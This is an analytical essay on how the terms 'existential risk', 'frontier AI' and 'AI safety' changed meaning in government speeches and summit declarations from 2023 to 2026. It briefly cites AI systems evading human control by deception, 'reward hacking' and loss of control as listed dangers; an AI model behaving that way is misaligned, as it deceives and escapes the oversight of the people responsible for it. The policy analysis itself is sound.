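# How the meaning of existential risk shifted in AI policy texts after 2023

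## What the terms meant when governments took them up

In 2023, governments borrowed the terms "existential risk", "frontier AI" and "AI safety" to talk about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). A small community of philosophers and computer scientists had shaped all three terms, mostly for its own use. In that community, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. AI safety means preventing harm from AI, though people in the field disagreed about which harms it covered.

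Governments borrowed the terms quickly. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the British government still thought it "premature" to regulate the models behind such chatbots, but eight months later it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). This section describes what the terms meant before officials and lawmakers, over the next three years, narrowed them, attached numbers to them, replaced them or dropped them.

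### Existential risk and global catastrophe

Most later writers start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. People can recover from an "endurable" disaster, or at least cope with it, while a "terminal" one kills them or cripples them permanently. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal, which would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

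Bostrom excluded some very large disasters from his definition of existential risk, including a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. He called the first two extremely horrible but said humanity could eventually recover from them. He included some disasters that people would survive. In the class he called "crunches", human life continues but permanently loses the chance to develop into "posthumanity", a goal that many people do not share and few ministers would want to defend. The paper gave AI no special prominence. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth in its rough ranking of sudden extinctions by probability, one place below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone switches it off.

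The philosopher Toby Ord defined the terms by potential alone: an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk threatens to do so. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguished three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. Ord did not mean "humanity" to exclude animals or whatever might succeed *Homo sapiens*, as a passage in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* makes clear. Philosophers have not settled on a definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether it should be based on lost potential at all, or on a fall in the expected value of the future.

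Outside philosophy, "existential risk" usually means only extinction. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay for the technology-ethics institute IEET, the philosopher Torres found this simpler sense more common in the literature and cited the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example. The difference matters when interpreting politicians' statements, because a minister who doubts that AI will kill everyone has not necessarily ruled out the dystopia Ord describes.

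Global catastrophe is a looser category that overlaps with extinction but does not require it. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge found no single crisp definition in a 2025 review of the field, *Extinction of the human species*. One proposed threshold the review reports is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another is a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people. US laws and bills on "catastrophic risk" later set far lower thresholds, in some cases more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

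### One decisive disaster or many smaller harms

Most people who worried about AI and extinction in 2023 pictured a sudden event in which a system far more intelligent than its makers pursues a goal they specified badly, and nobody can stop it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh called this the decisive hypothesis and quoted Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh contrasted it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms from AI build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks until a further shock, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse.

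The mechanism comes from systems analysis. A local failure spreads along the connections between institutions, feedback loops amplify it, and past some threshold the whole system changes state. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, hijacked household devices attack power grids, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. Each of these would normally count as an "ethical" or "social" risk, but together they leave the world too fragile to recover.

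The contrast with the older literature is a little exaggerated. Bostrom's taxonomy already included slow endings, which he called "whimpers", and his definition doesn't specify how quickly a catastrophe must unfold. The older writers mostly lacked an account of how ordinary AI harms could lead to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh offers one as a thought experiment, which shows that such a route is coherent but not how probable it is or where the threshold for catastrophe lies.

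The definition still matters a good deal politically. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of biased AI, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. The accumulative definition no longer supports that ranking. Under it, a government that spends money on countering disinformation or surveillance may be working on existential risk without using the term.

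### The extinction statement of May 2023

A one-sentence statement carried the idea to governments. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023 with the signatures of Hinton, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and many academics. The signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

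The one-sentence warning that AI executives signed in 2023 used the narrow sense of existential risk, which covers only extinction. It doesn't use the word "existential" or mention lost potential, and it doesn't specify which AI systems might cause extinction, how they might do so, or who should do what about it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the statement was deliberately short, with a preamble explaining that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help.

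The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war blurs the meaning further. In a review, ÓhÉigeartaigh considers a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction and judges that nuclear war would probably not cause it directly. Some people would survive most catastrophes of either kind. A reader could therefore endorse the sentence while thinking of millions of deaths, and an official could restate it as "catastrophic risk" without thinking that the meaning had changed.

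### Where "frontier AI" came from

About six weeks later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, offered governments a term better suited to regulation. It used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten the public with severe harm. (Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks.) The paper's examples of such capabilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each person, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

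The paper's definition covered models that "could" have dangerous capabilities, so that rules would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. According to the paper, no model then in use had yet shown such capabilities, so in July 2023 the category had no confirmed members. The definition excluded narrow systems, such as a program that designs toxic molecules, however dangerous they were. The paper also avoided the phrase "general-purpose AI" because the European Union was already using it in its draft AI Act.

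The definition was admittedly too vague for law, and the group was split over it. Some authors preferred to leave danger out and define the frontier as development that aims at new and broad abilities, for instance by using more computing power than any model already in use. An appendix suggested a possible threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, which at the time would have cost around $100 million or more. Such a threshold is simple to apply because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross it. But the paper noted that better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount of compute, so more and more capable models would fall below a fixed threshold. It suggested that a formula might lower the threshold over time.

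Industry adopted the word "frontier" within weeks. Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July, the date on Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). Google's *Frontier Model Forum* gives the body's definition of frontier models as large, versatile models whose abilities go beyond those "currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition no longer mentions danger. Read literally, it also excludes every existing model, since none can exceed the best of them.

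When governments took up the term "frontier AI", it could mean either AI that might be dangerous or the most advanced AI. Britain renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. People who commented on the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) still reported confusion about how frontier AI, foundation models and artificial general intelligence differed. As late as November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defined frontier AI by capability and deliberately set no compute threshold.

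### "AI safety" before the summit

Of the three terms, "AI safety" had the least settled meaning. One line runs through engineering. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed "AI safety engineering" in 2013 because he thought the existing field of machine ethics misguided, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) relates. Another line begins with Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studied superhuman AI as an existential risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) follows that concern into machine learning through a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned it into five technical problems:

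- harmful side effects of pursuing a goal
- "reward hacking", where a system scores well without doing the task
- supervising systems whose work people cannot check in full
- trying out new actions without causing disaster
- behaving well in conditions unlike those of training

None of the five mentions extinction, and a cleaning robot can exhibit most of them.

Researchers on bias, privacy and discrimination were meanwhile working to prevent harm from AI under other names, chiefly "ethics" and "fairness". In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask whether this work belongs to AI safety. They find that many safety researchers accept a broad definition that includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. In practice, though, the same community tends to reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems or to treat the field as a branch of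 safety engineering, and either approach leaves work on bias at the margins of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad definition, partly because a field's boundary helps determine who gets funding and whom politicians consult as experts.

Another distinction is between accidental and deliberate harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm, so a terrorist's use of a chatbot falls under "AI security". Anderljung and colleagues had listed that case first among the dangers of frontier AI.

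British politicians came to the term "AI safety" through concerns about bias. Ritchie and colleagues describe how a Commons committee worried about biased systems in 2016 and a Lords committee concluded in 2018 that AI's real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature" than superintelligence. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a summit on "AI safety" in June 2023, the phrase could cover everything Parliament had been discussing for seven years, but the summit's organisers meant something much closer to Anderljung's list.

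### How much force each kind of text has

How much the same words bind people depends greatly on where they appear. A speech binds nobody, but it is evidence of what a leader wanted an audience to hear, and sometimes of what officials will do next.

A summit declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration, is a political promise among governments. No court enforces it, and a government that ignores it risks embarrassment at most. But diplomats bargain over the wording, so the final text shows what every signatory was willing to accept. Voluntary commitments by companies, like those AI developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, have about the same force.

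A US executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can place duties on companies only where the constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power. It cannot appropriate money, and the next president can revoke it. Within those limits, Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report training runs and safety tests to the government.

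A statute binds companies and officials until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down, and it usually carries penalties. A bill has no legal force, so it is better evidence of what its sponsors wanted than of what a country decided. Promises of legislation can also weaken or stall, as they did in Britain. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In its first King's Speech, the new Labour government spoke of "appropriate legislation", but it had yet to deliver any when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

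### Four questions to put to a text

Such different documents can be compared on four points: who or what suffers the harm, how large the harm must be, what causes it, and who then has a duty to do what. The founding texts already differ on these points.

| Text | Who or what suffers | How large | Cause | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 definition | Intelligent life that began on Earth | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | Any | None |
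| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 statement | Humanity | Extinction | AI, with no type given | A "global priority", for nobody in particular |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | The public | "Severe", with no number | Misuse of, or accidents with, highly capable foundation models | Proposed standards, reporting and enforcement for developers |
| Google and partners, July 2023 definition | Nobody named | No threshold | None named | Voluntary, for members of the Forum |

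Counting how often "existential" occurs doesn't show what speakers meant by it. In a speech during the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked whether a pensioner's loss of health cover to a faulty algorithm was not "existential for him". *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes that line and the judgement at the summit that current systems "do not present an existential risk". A count would include both as mentions of existential risk, though Harris had changed the word's meaning and the summit's participants were denying that current systems posed the danger.

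Academic literature has the same problem. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases for papers that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction". They found 188 distinct papers and kept 81 after checking which ones dealt with existential risk and AI.

Even the word "risk" has several meanings. Kasirzadeh lists four: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Two officials can agree that a risk is "small" when one means that the event is unlikely and the other means that it would do little harm.

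When analysts sort texts into categories, the results depend partly on their own choices. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used language models to sort papers into "safety" and "ethics", with definitions that sent most work on social bias to ethics. The paper warns that its result for research on race is therefore "partly true by construction". It is as easy to err the other way by relying on the word "existential", because a law can describe an AI system that escapes human control, and attach heavy duties to it, without using that word.

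### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **March 2023:** open letter for a six-month pause in AI training; British white paper on AI regulation
- **30 May 2023:** extinction statement
- **July 2023:** *Frontier AI Regulation*; Frontier Model Forum
- **October 2023:** Biden's executive order on AI
- **November 2023:** Bletchley Park summit; UK AI Safety Institute
- **May 2024:** Seoul summit
- **August 2024:** EU AI Act in force
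- **September 2024:** veto of California's bill SB 1047
- **January 2025:** revocation of Biden's order
- **February 2025:** Paris summit; UK AI Security Institute
- **September 2025:** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act
- **June 2026:** US executive order on covered frontier models
- **September 2026:** "Super Intelligence" as the US executive branch's name for AI

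## How leaders spoke of existential risk

On 13 September 2023, less than four months after the extinction statement was published in May, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated its warning in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament in Strasbourg. Over the following three years, other leaders quoted the warning, used its terms more broadly, left it out or mocked it.

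### Von der Leyen and Sunak quote the statement

Von der Leyen (2023) opened *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* by reminding members of the European Parliament that Europeans would vote in just under 300 days. The legislators had not yet finished the AI law. According to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023), she recalled that "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" had called for action on the risk of extinction. She didn't say that she shared their estimate, and quoting them let her raise the risk without defending a view on how likely it was.

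Von der Leyen's proposals were milder than the warning. She wanted a global panel of scientists, technology firms and independent experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to assess AI's effects on societies. In *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*, Mangin reported for the news service Agence Europe that von der Leyen also pressed the Parliament to adopt the AI Act quickly, ahead of a negotiating round with the member states on 2 October. The warning thus supported a bill that the Commission had proposed in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement. She also promised AI companies access to the EU's supercomputers, which would help them build more capable models. When negotiators agreed the Act in December, they called the dangers of the largest models "systemic risk".

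Rishi Sunak quoted the same sentence six weeks later, in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, a week before he hosted the Bletchley summit. He said AI might help people build chemical or biological weapons, terrorists might use it to spread fear, and criminals might use it for fraud and cyberattacks. In what he called the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind "sometimes referred to as 'super intelligence'". He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet and that some experts thought it would never happen.

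Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate". He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, because until then only the companies that built them had done so. The government launched it at Bletchley a week later and said its work would cover the same range of risks Sunak had described, from bias and misinformation up to humanity losing control of AI.

Neither leader used the word "existential" in the passage on extinction, but it appears in a discussion paper that Britain's Government Office for Science published with Sunak's speech. The office found too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, and added that many experts considered this very unlikely. The paper is one of the few government documents that contain the word, and it imposed no duties on anyone.

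### Kamala Harris in London

Harris gave a sixteen-minute speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, which was about fifty miles away. Her audience included the former prime minister Theresa May and people from companies, civil society, universities and foreign governments. She told them that she would join Sunak's summit the next day and that for now she would "speak more broadly" about American work on AI (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*).

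She began with a meaning close to the researchers'. She warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks larger than any before and of "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said these threats were often called existential because they could endanger the existence of humanity. This was already a slightly looser use of the word, since a weapon that kills millions would leave billions alive. Both examples involve people misusing AI, and she didn't mention the loss of control that Sunak had described six days earlier.

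Then she turned to threats that were already doing harm and that "to many people, also feel existential", and gave four cases:

- an elderly man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm
- an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs
- a young father goes to prison wrongly because of biased facial recognition
- people around the world cannot tell fact from fiction in a flood of AI-made disinformation

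After each case she asked whether it was not existential: for him, for her, for his family and, in the last case, for democracy.

Harris may have redefined "existential" or only extended its meaning for effect. If she redefined it, the word should carry the new sense wherever it appears afterwards; otherwise, it should still have its old sense at the end of the passage.

In ordinary English, a threat is existential to something, such as a firm, a marriage or a state. Researchers took that something to be humanity and then stopped mentioning it. Harris used the word "for" to specify who was threatened, and her answer changed from case to case. Her examples fit Bostrom's 2002 scheme, where a catastrophe for one man belongs in the "personal" row, but Bostrom didn't call anything in that row existential.

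Most of the other evidence in the transcript suggests that she was extending the term. She says the present harms "feel" existential and calls them "additional" to the threats she started with. She says that threats to humanity "demand global action", but makes a smaller claim about the others, which "also demand our action". All six of her uses of "existential" come in this passage. When she mentions the largest dangers again a few sentences later, she calls them "threats to humanity as a whole". She wouldn't have needed that phrase if "existential threats" still identified only those dangers, so perhaps she had noticed that it no longer did after her four questions.

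Harris openly redefined "AI safety". She said that "to define AI safety", governments must address the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to all of humanity to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defended roughly the same broad definition two years later. Harris used her four questions to argue that if losing his health cover is existential for a pensioner, a field that exists to prevent existential harm has no good reason to ignore him.

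The argument fails as strict logic because "existential" refers to one man's life in the premise and to the human species in the conclusion. It works better as a claim about priorities, which needs only the premise that serious harm to a person today deserves a government's attention. The fourth case, a flood of disinformation, is harder to dismiss as rhetoric. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the breakdown of public debate is part of a route to irreversible collapse, so such a flood could count as an existential risk in something like the researchers' own sense. But Harris didn't argue this. She was concerned for democracy and made no claim about humanity's long-term future.

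At least one news outlet kept the old meaning of "existential" when it covered Harris's speech. LBC's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI* (2023) reported that she wanted to go beyond "existential" fears, by which it meant cyberattacks and bioweapons, and listed bias, discrimination and disinformation as the further risks. Under Harris's redefinition, those would have been existential fears too. She did not present the speech as a quarrel with her host, Sunak, and praised his "great leadership" at Bletchley the next day (Harris, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, 2023).

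Most of the policies she announced related to her four cases. The administration would set up a programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals, companies would build tools to help people recognise AI-made images and sound, and federal agencies would get rules for their own use of AI. Ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to causes that included workers' rights and preventing discrimination. Thirty countries had joined an American commitment on the responsible military use of AI. Two measures covered the most capable models. Developers would have to send the results of safety tests to the government, and a new US AI Safety Institute would write standards for testing.

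Little of this can have resulted from the speech, because Biden had signed his executive order on AI two days earlier and Harris was presenting work that officials had already done. *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the White House fact sheet for her trip, groups the measures under the "safe and responsible use" of AI. Biden's order doesn't contain the word "existential" in either sense. Neither does the Bletchley Declaration, which governments published on the day she spoke and which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The wider meaning of "safety" outlasted her use of "existential" in Washington, though it also gave the next administration more to object to.

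### Vance sets opportunity against safety

JD Vance, the new US vice-president, addressed heads of government and company executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which he said had been the title of the conference a couple of years before. He argued that the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by hand-wringing about safety.

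Vance didn't mention the extinction warning. He warned instead that heavy regulation could "kill a transformative industry", that authoritarian governments could use AI for surveillance and censorship, and that large companies might ask for safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained valid, but wanted the focus on growth.

Vance also supported protecting children from predators online but objected to keeping adults from opinions that a government considers misinformation. Fifteen months earlier, Harris had included disinformation in "AI safety". Once the term covered both engineered pathogens and false news stories, a politician who disliked government action against false news had a reason to distrust the whole term. Her broad definition probably made "safety" easier to attack, although Vance's complaint about regulation did not depend on it.

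The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's statement. Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The speech probably did not cause the change, since an institute does not usually get a new name and remit in three days. In Washington, Trump had already revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, three weeks before Vance spoke.

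### Trump gives the UN a new name for AI

Donald Trump did bring up extinction, in order to reject it. He turned to AI near the end of his speech to the UN General Assembly in New York on 22 September 2026, which lasted about 38 minutes by the timing in Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, found no official White House transcript that day and noticed that news outlets' versions differed in places, so Trump's exact wording is less certain than Harris's.

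In remarks transcribed in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said "artificial" made the technology sound fake, so all US documents would call it "super intelligence", and he hoped the rest of the world's would too. He also said the people who now thought AI was "going to kill us all" were the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within twelve years.

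Trump offered no evidence that they were the same people. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, pointed out that his claim about climate change was false and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who had recently called for more regulation. Trump's paraphrase was still closer to the 2023 statement than Harris's examples were, because it described AI killing everyone. A search for "existential" would find six uses in her speech but would miss his passage.

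Trump did not mention that "superintelligence", his new name for AI, already had a narrower meaning. Bostrom, and Sunak at the Royal Society, used it for the kind of AI that might escape human control. Stan traces Trump's choice of word to the AI laboratories. Trump seems to have picked it for the sound. Kovac reports that days before the speech he had asked his followers online to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence, and "superintelligence" was not an option. The change makes it harder to warn, in official American English, that superintelligence could kill us all, because the speaker now seems to be talking about every chatbot and spam filter, and a listener can fairly call that absurd.

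Trump still allowed for some oversight of the technology. He called it "amazing", "but we have to be careful", and said the Department of Justice would watch it and rein things in if necessary. An executive order that month required the executive branch to use the new name. Trump's wording, unlike Harris's, thus went straight into an official text.

### "Under human control"

Other leaders at the UN that week were more worried. AP's *UN leaders' meeting convenes with secretary-general calling for 'world built on interdependence'* (2026) lists AI with war, climate change and inequality among the challenges facing the meeting as António Guterres gave his last address to it as secretary-general. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the leaders of more than 20 countries, not including the United States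 or China, had just signed a call for binding safety measures, which warned that AI could develop faster than people's ability to control it.

Two days after Trump's speech, China's president, Xi Jinping, said publicly at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control". The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) called it the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi repeated the point in private, according to China's official summary of the talks, quoted in Stan's *Always under human control* (2026): "AI must be kept under human control."

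Xi's formula sets out what governments should do but not what would happen if they failed. It is easy to agree with because it is vague. A listener could take it as a warning about AI systems that escape their makers, a rule for weapons, or a case for the state's authority over companies. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that Xi also asked both countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", and China had been complaining about American limits on chip exports. He may well have been worried about both loss of control and the chip rules.

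The accounts of the meeting differ on what to call the technology. A few hours beforehand, Trump posted that "Super Intelligence (SI)" would be a big topic, that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. The Chinese summary instead quotes him as saying "AI concerns the future of humanity", which sounds rather like the 2023 statement. The White House said afterwards that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese summary and Xinhua's English report both kept "AI". Each government published the vocabulary it preferred, so a summary of private talks is weaker evidence of what a leader said than a recording or a full transcript.

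Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi again called for human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This agreement is much narrower than Xi's call for human control, since it covers only military decisions and doesn't address whether people could stop a civilian system that acted on its own.

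### What a speech is evidence of

The four questions from the previous section bring out how far the speeches differ.

| Speech | Who or what suffers | How large | Cause | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, September 2023 | Humanity | Extinction | AI, with no type given | Lawmakers to pass the AI Act; countries to set up an expert panel |
| Sunak, October 2023 | The public; in the extreme case, humanity | From fraud up to extinction | Terrorists and criminals; loss of control | The state to test models |
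| Harris, November 2023 | Anyone from one person to all of humanity | From one ruined life up to extinction | Misuse, and faulty or biased systems | Governments, companies and civil society |
| Vance, February 2025 | The AI industry, free speech | No size given | Regulation, censorship, hostile states | Governments to hold back |
| Trump, September 2026 | "Us all", in a claim he rejected | Everyone's death, also rejected | AI and robots | Justice Department to watch |
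| Xi, September 2026 | Nobody named | No size given | Misuse; AI outside human control | Both countries to keep control |

All three speakers in 2023 treated extinction as a possibility that governments should take seriously. Of the three later speakers, only Trump discussed it, and he described it as other people's hysteria. Six speeches are too few to establish a trend, particularly when two come from the same administration, but they are good evidence of what each speaker wanted a word to suggest. Harris wanted "existential" to make people think of a pensioner, and Vance wanted "safety" to suggest timidity.

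Leaders' speeches are much poorer evidence of what governments did. The AI Act, Biden's order and the revocation of that order were all under way or finished before the speeches that accompanied them. Sunak's institute and Trump's new name are the clearest cases of a leader's words turning into official action, and in both the leader was announcing his own government's decision. A speech can also mislead about what comes next. Trump rejected global control of AI on 22 September, but within days the White House agreed with China to set up a channel for AI safety.

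## What summit declarations and joint statements said

Governments agreed on joint texts at the AI summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, held between November 2023 and February 2026. None of the four texts contains the word "existential". "Catastrophic" appears once, in the Bletchley Declaration, and "safety" no longer appears in the New Delhi text. Because governments usually negotiate in private, joint texts are better evidence of what all the signatories would accept than of what any one government wanted.

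### The wording side by side

The Bletchley text below is from the UK government's official copy, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). For Seoul, the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the leaders' declaration, its annex and the statement that ministers signed a day later. The companies' commitments are in the policy database AGORA under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Paris text is the French presidency's version of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). An Indian embassy published the New Delhi declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026).

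The counts cover the running text of each document, excluding its title, section headings, footnotes and list of signatories. They include uses in names such as "AI Safety Summit" but not the related words "safe" and "safely".

| Text | Frontier AI defined as | Gravest harm named | "safety" | "catastrophic" | "existential" | Who signed | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | General-purpose models, and some harmful narrow AI, that match or exceed "today's most advanced models" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 12 | 1 | 0 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To study frontier risks together and build policies that may differ by country |
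| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | No definition | None | 8, and 14 in the annex | 0 | 0 | 10 countries and the EU | To support safety institutes and joint research |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | No definition | "Severe risks" from chemical or biological weapons, or from AI that evades human oversight | 19 | 0 | 0 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
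| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | General-purpose AI that matches or exceeds "the most advanced models" | "Severe risks" that become "intolerable" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 16 companies at first | To publish safety frameworks, and to stop if they cannot keep risks below their thresholds |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No definition | Risks to "information integrity" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 57 countries and various organisations, without the US or UK | To widen access to AI and study its effects on energy and jobs |
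| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No definition | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, UK and China | To cooperate through voluntary platforms and guidelines |

The larger counts are somewhat inflated. Six of the nineteen uses of "safety" in the Seoul ministers' statement are in references to safety institutes, the Bletchley summit or a scientific report. Two more concern other kinds of safety, one in a passage on employees in industries that adopt AI and the other in a reference to disasters and accidents. The drop from one use of "catastrophic" to none is too small to mean much by itself, and what the texts describe matters more than the word counts.

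### Bletchley's "catastrophic"

The Bletchley Declaration deals with everyday harms before extreme ones. It lists bias, privacy, fairness and human oversight among the issues governments need to address, adds the danger of deceptive content, and calls all of these "critically important". It then turns to the particular risks of frontier AI.

The Bletchley Declaration's definition of the frontier avoids two problems in the definitions that researchers and companies wrote in July 2023. It covers models that match the best existing ones as well as those that exceed them, and it includes "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm.

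The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI by comparison with "today's" most advanced models. Read literally, this fixes the standard at the level of November 2023, which many ordinary models have since passed. The definition companies adopted in Seoul omits "today's", so its standard rises as the field advances. It also omits narrow AI, which the Bletchley definition had included.

The declaration lists deliberate misuse of a model and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as possible causes of substantial risk. Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, so the second cause is a diplomatic description of the loss of control that Sunak had warned about a week earlier. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI making disinformation worse.

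The declaration then uses "catastrophic" for the only time, in a sentence about the "potential" for such harm from the most significant capabilities of these models. The sentence gives no number or probability and doesn't specify who would suffer. Some press reports said who was at risk. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", which is much closer to the extinction statement than the text they signed.

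The Bletchley Declaration doesn't explain why it uses "catastrophic" rather than "existential", so any explanation is an inference. Part of the reason is probably that "existential" would have divided governments that could all accept "catastrophic". A government that believed AI might cause human extinction could sign, because extinction would be a catastrophe. So could a government that was thinking only of an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid and had no view on superintelligence. US laws later used "catastrophic" for harms that most people would survive, but the Bletchley text sets no upper limit on the harm.

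The word "existential" was also contested that week. Britain's own science office had just reported that many experts considered an existential threat from AI very unlikely. In London, on the day governments published the declaration, Harris applied the word to one man's health cover.

The Bletchley Declaration's use of "catastrophic" rather than "existential" helped get the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia to sign the same account of the problem. They agreed to little else. Each country could set its own policies to suit its "national circumstances". The declaration said that developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but it only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

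A smaller group worked on testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a meeting on the summit's second day between ten AI companies and the leaders of ten countries and the EU. China was not there. The same ten countries and the EU later signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. China had signed the statement of shared concern at Bletchley, but it was not part of the group arranging tests.

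### Too alarmist, or not concerned enough with the present

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objected that the declaration went too far. There is a reasonable case for this view. Four months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had written that no model then in use had shown the dangerous capabilities they feared. The declaration also says these capabilities are hard to predict and not fully understood. A government that signs a warning of catastrophe on that basis may struggle to resist heavy rules, even if evidence of the danger never emerges.

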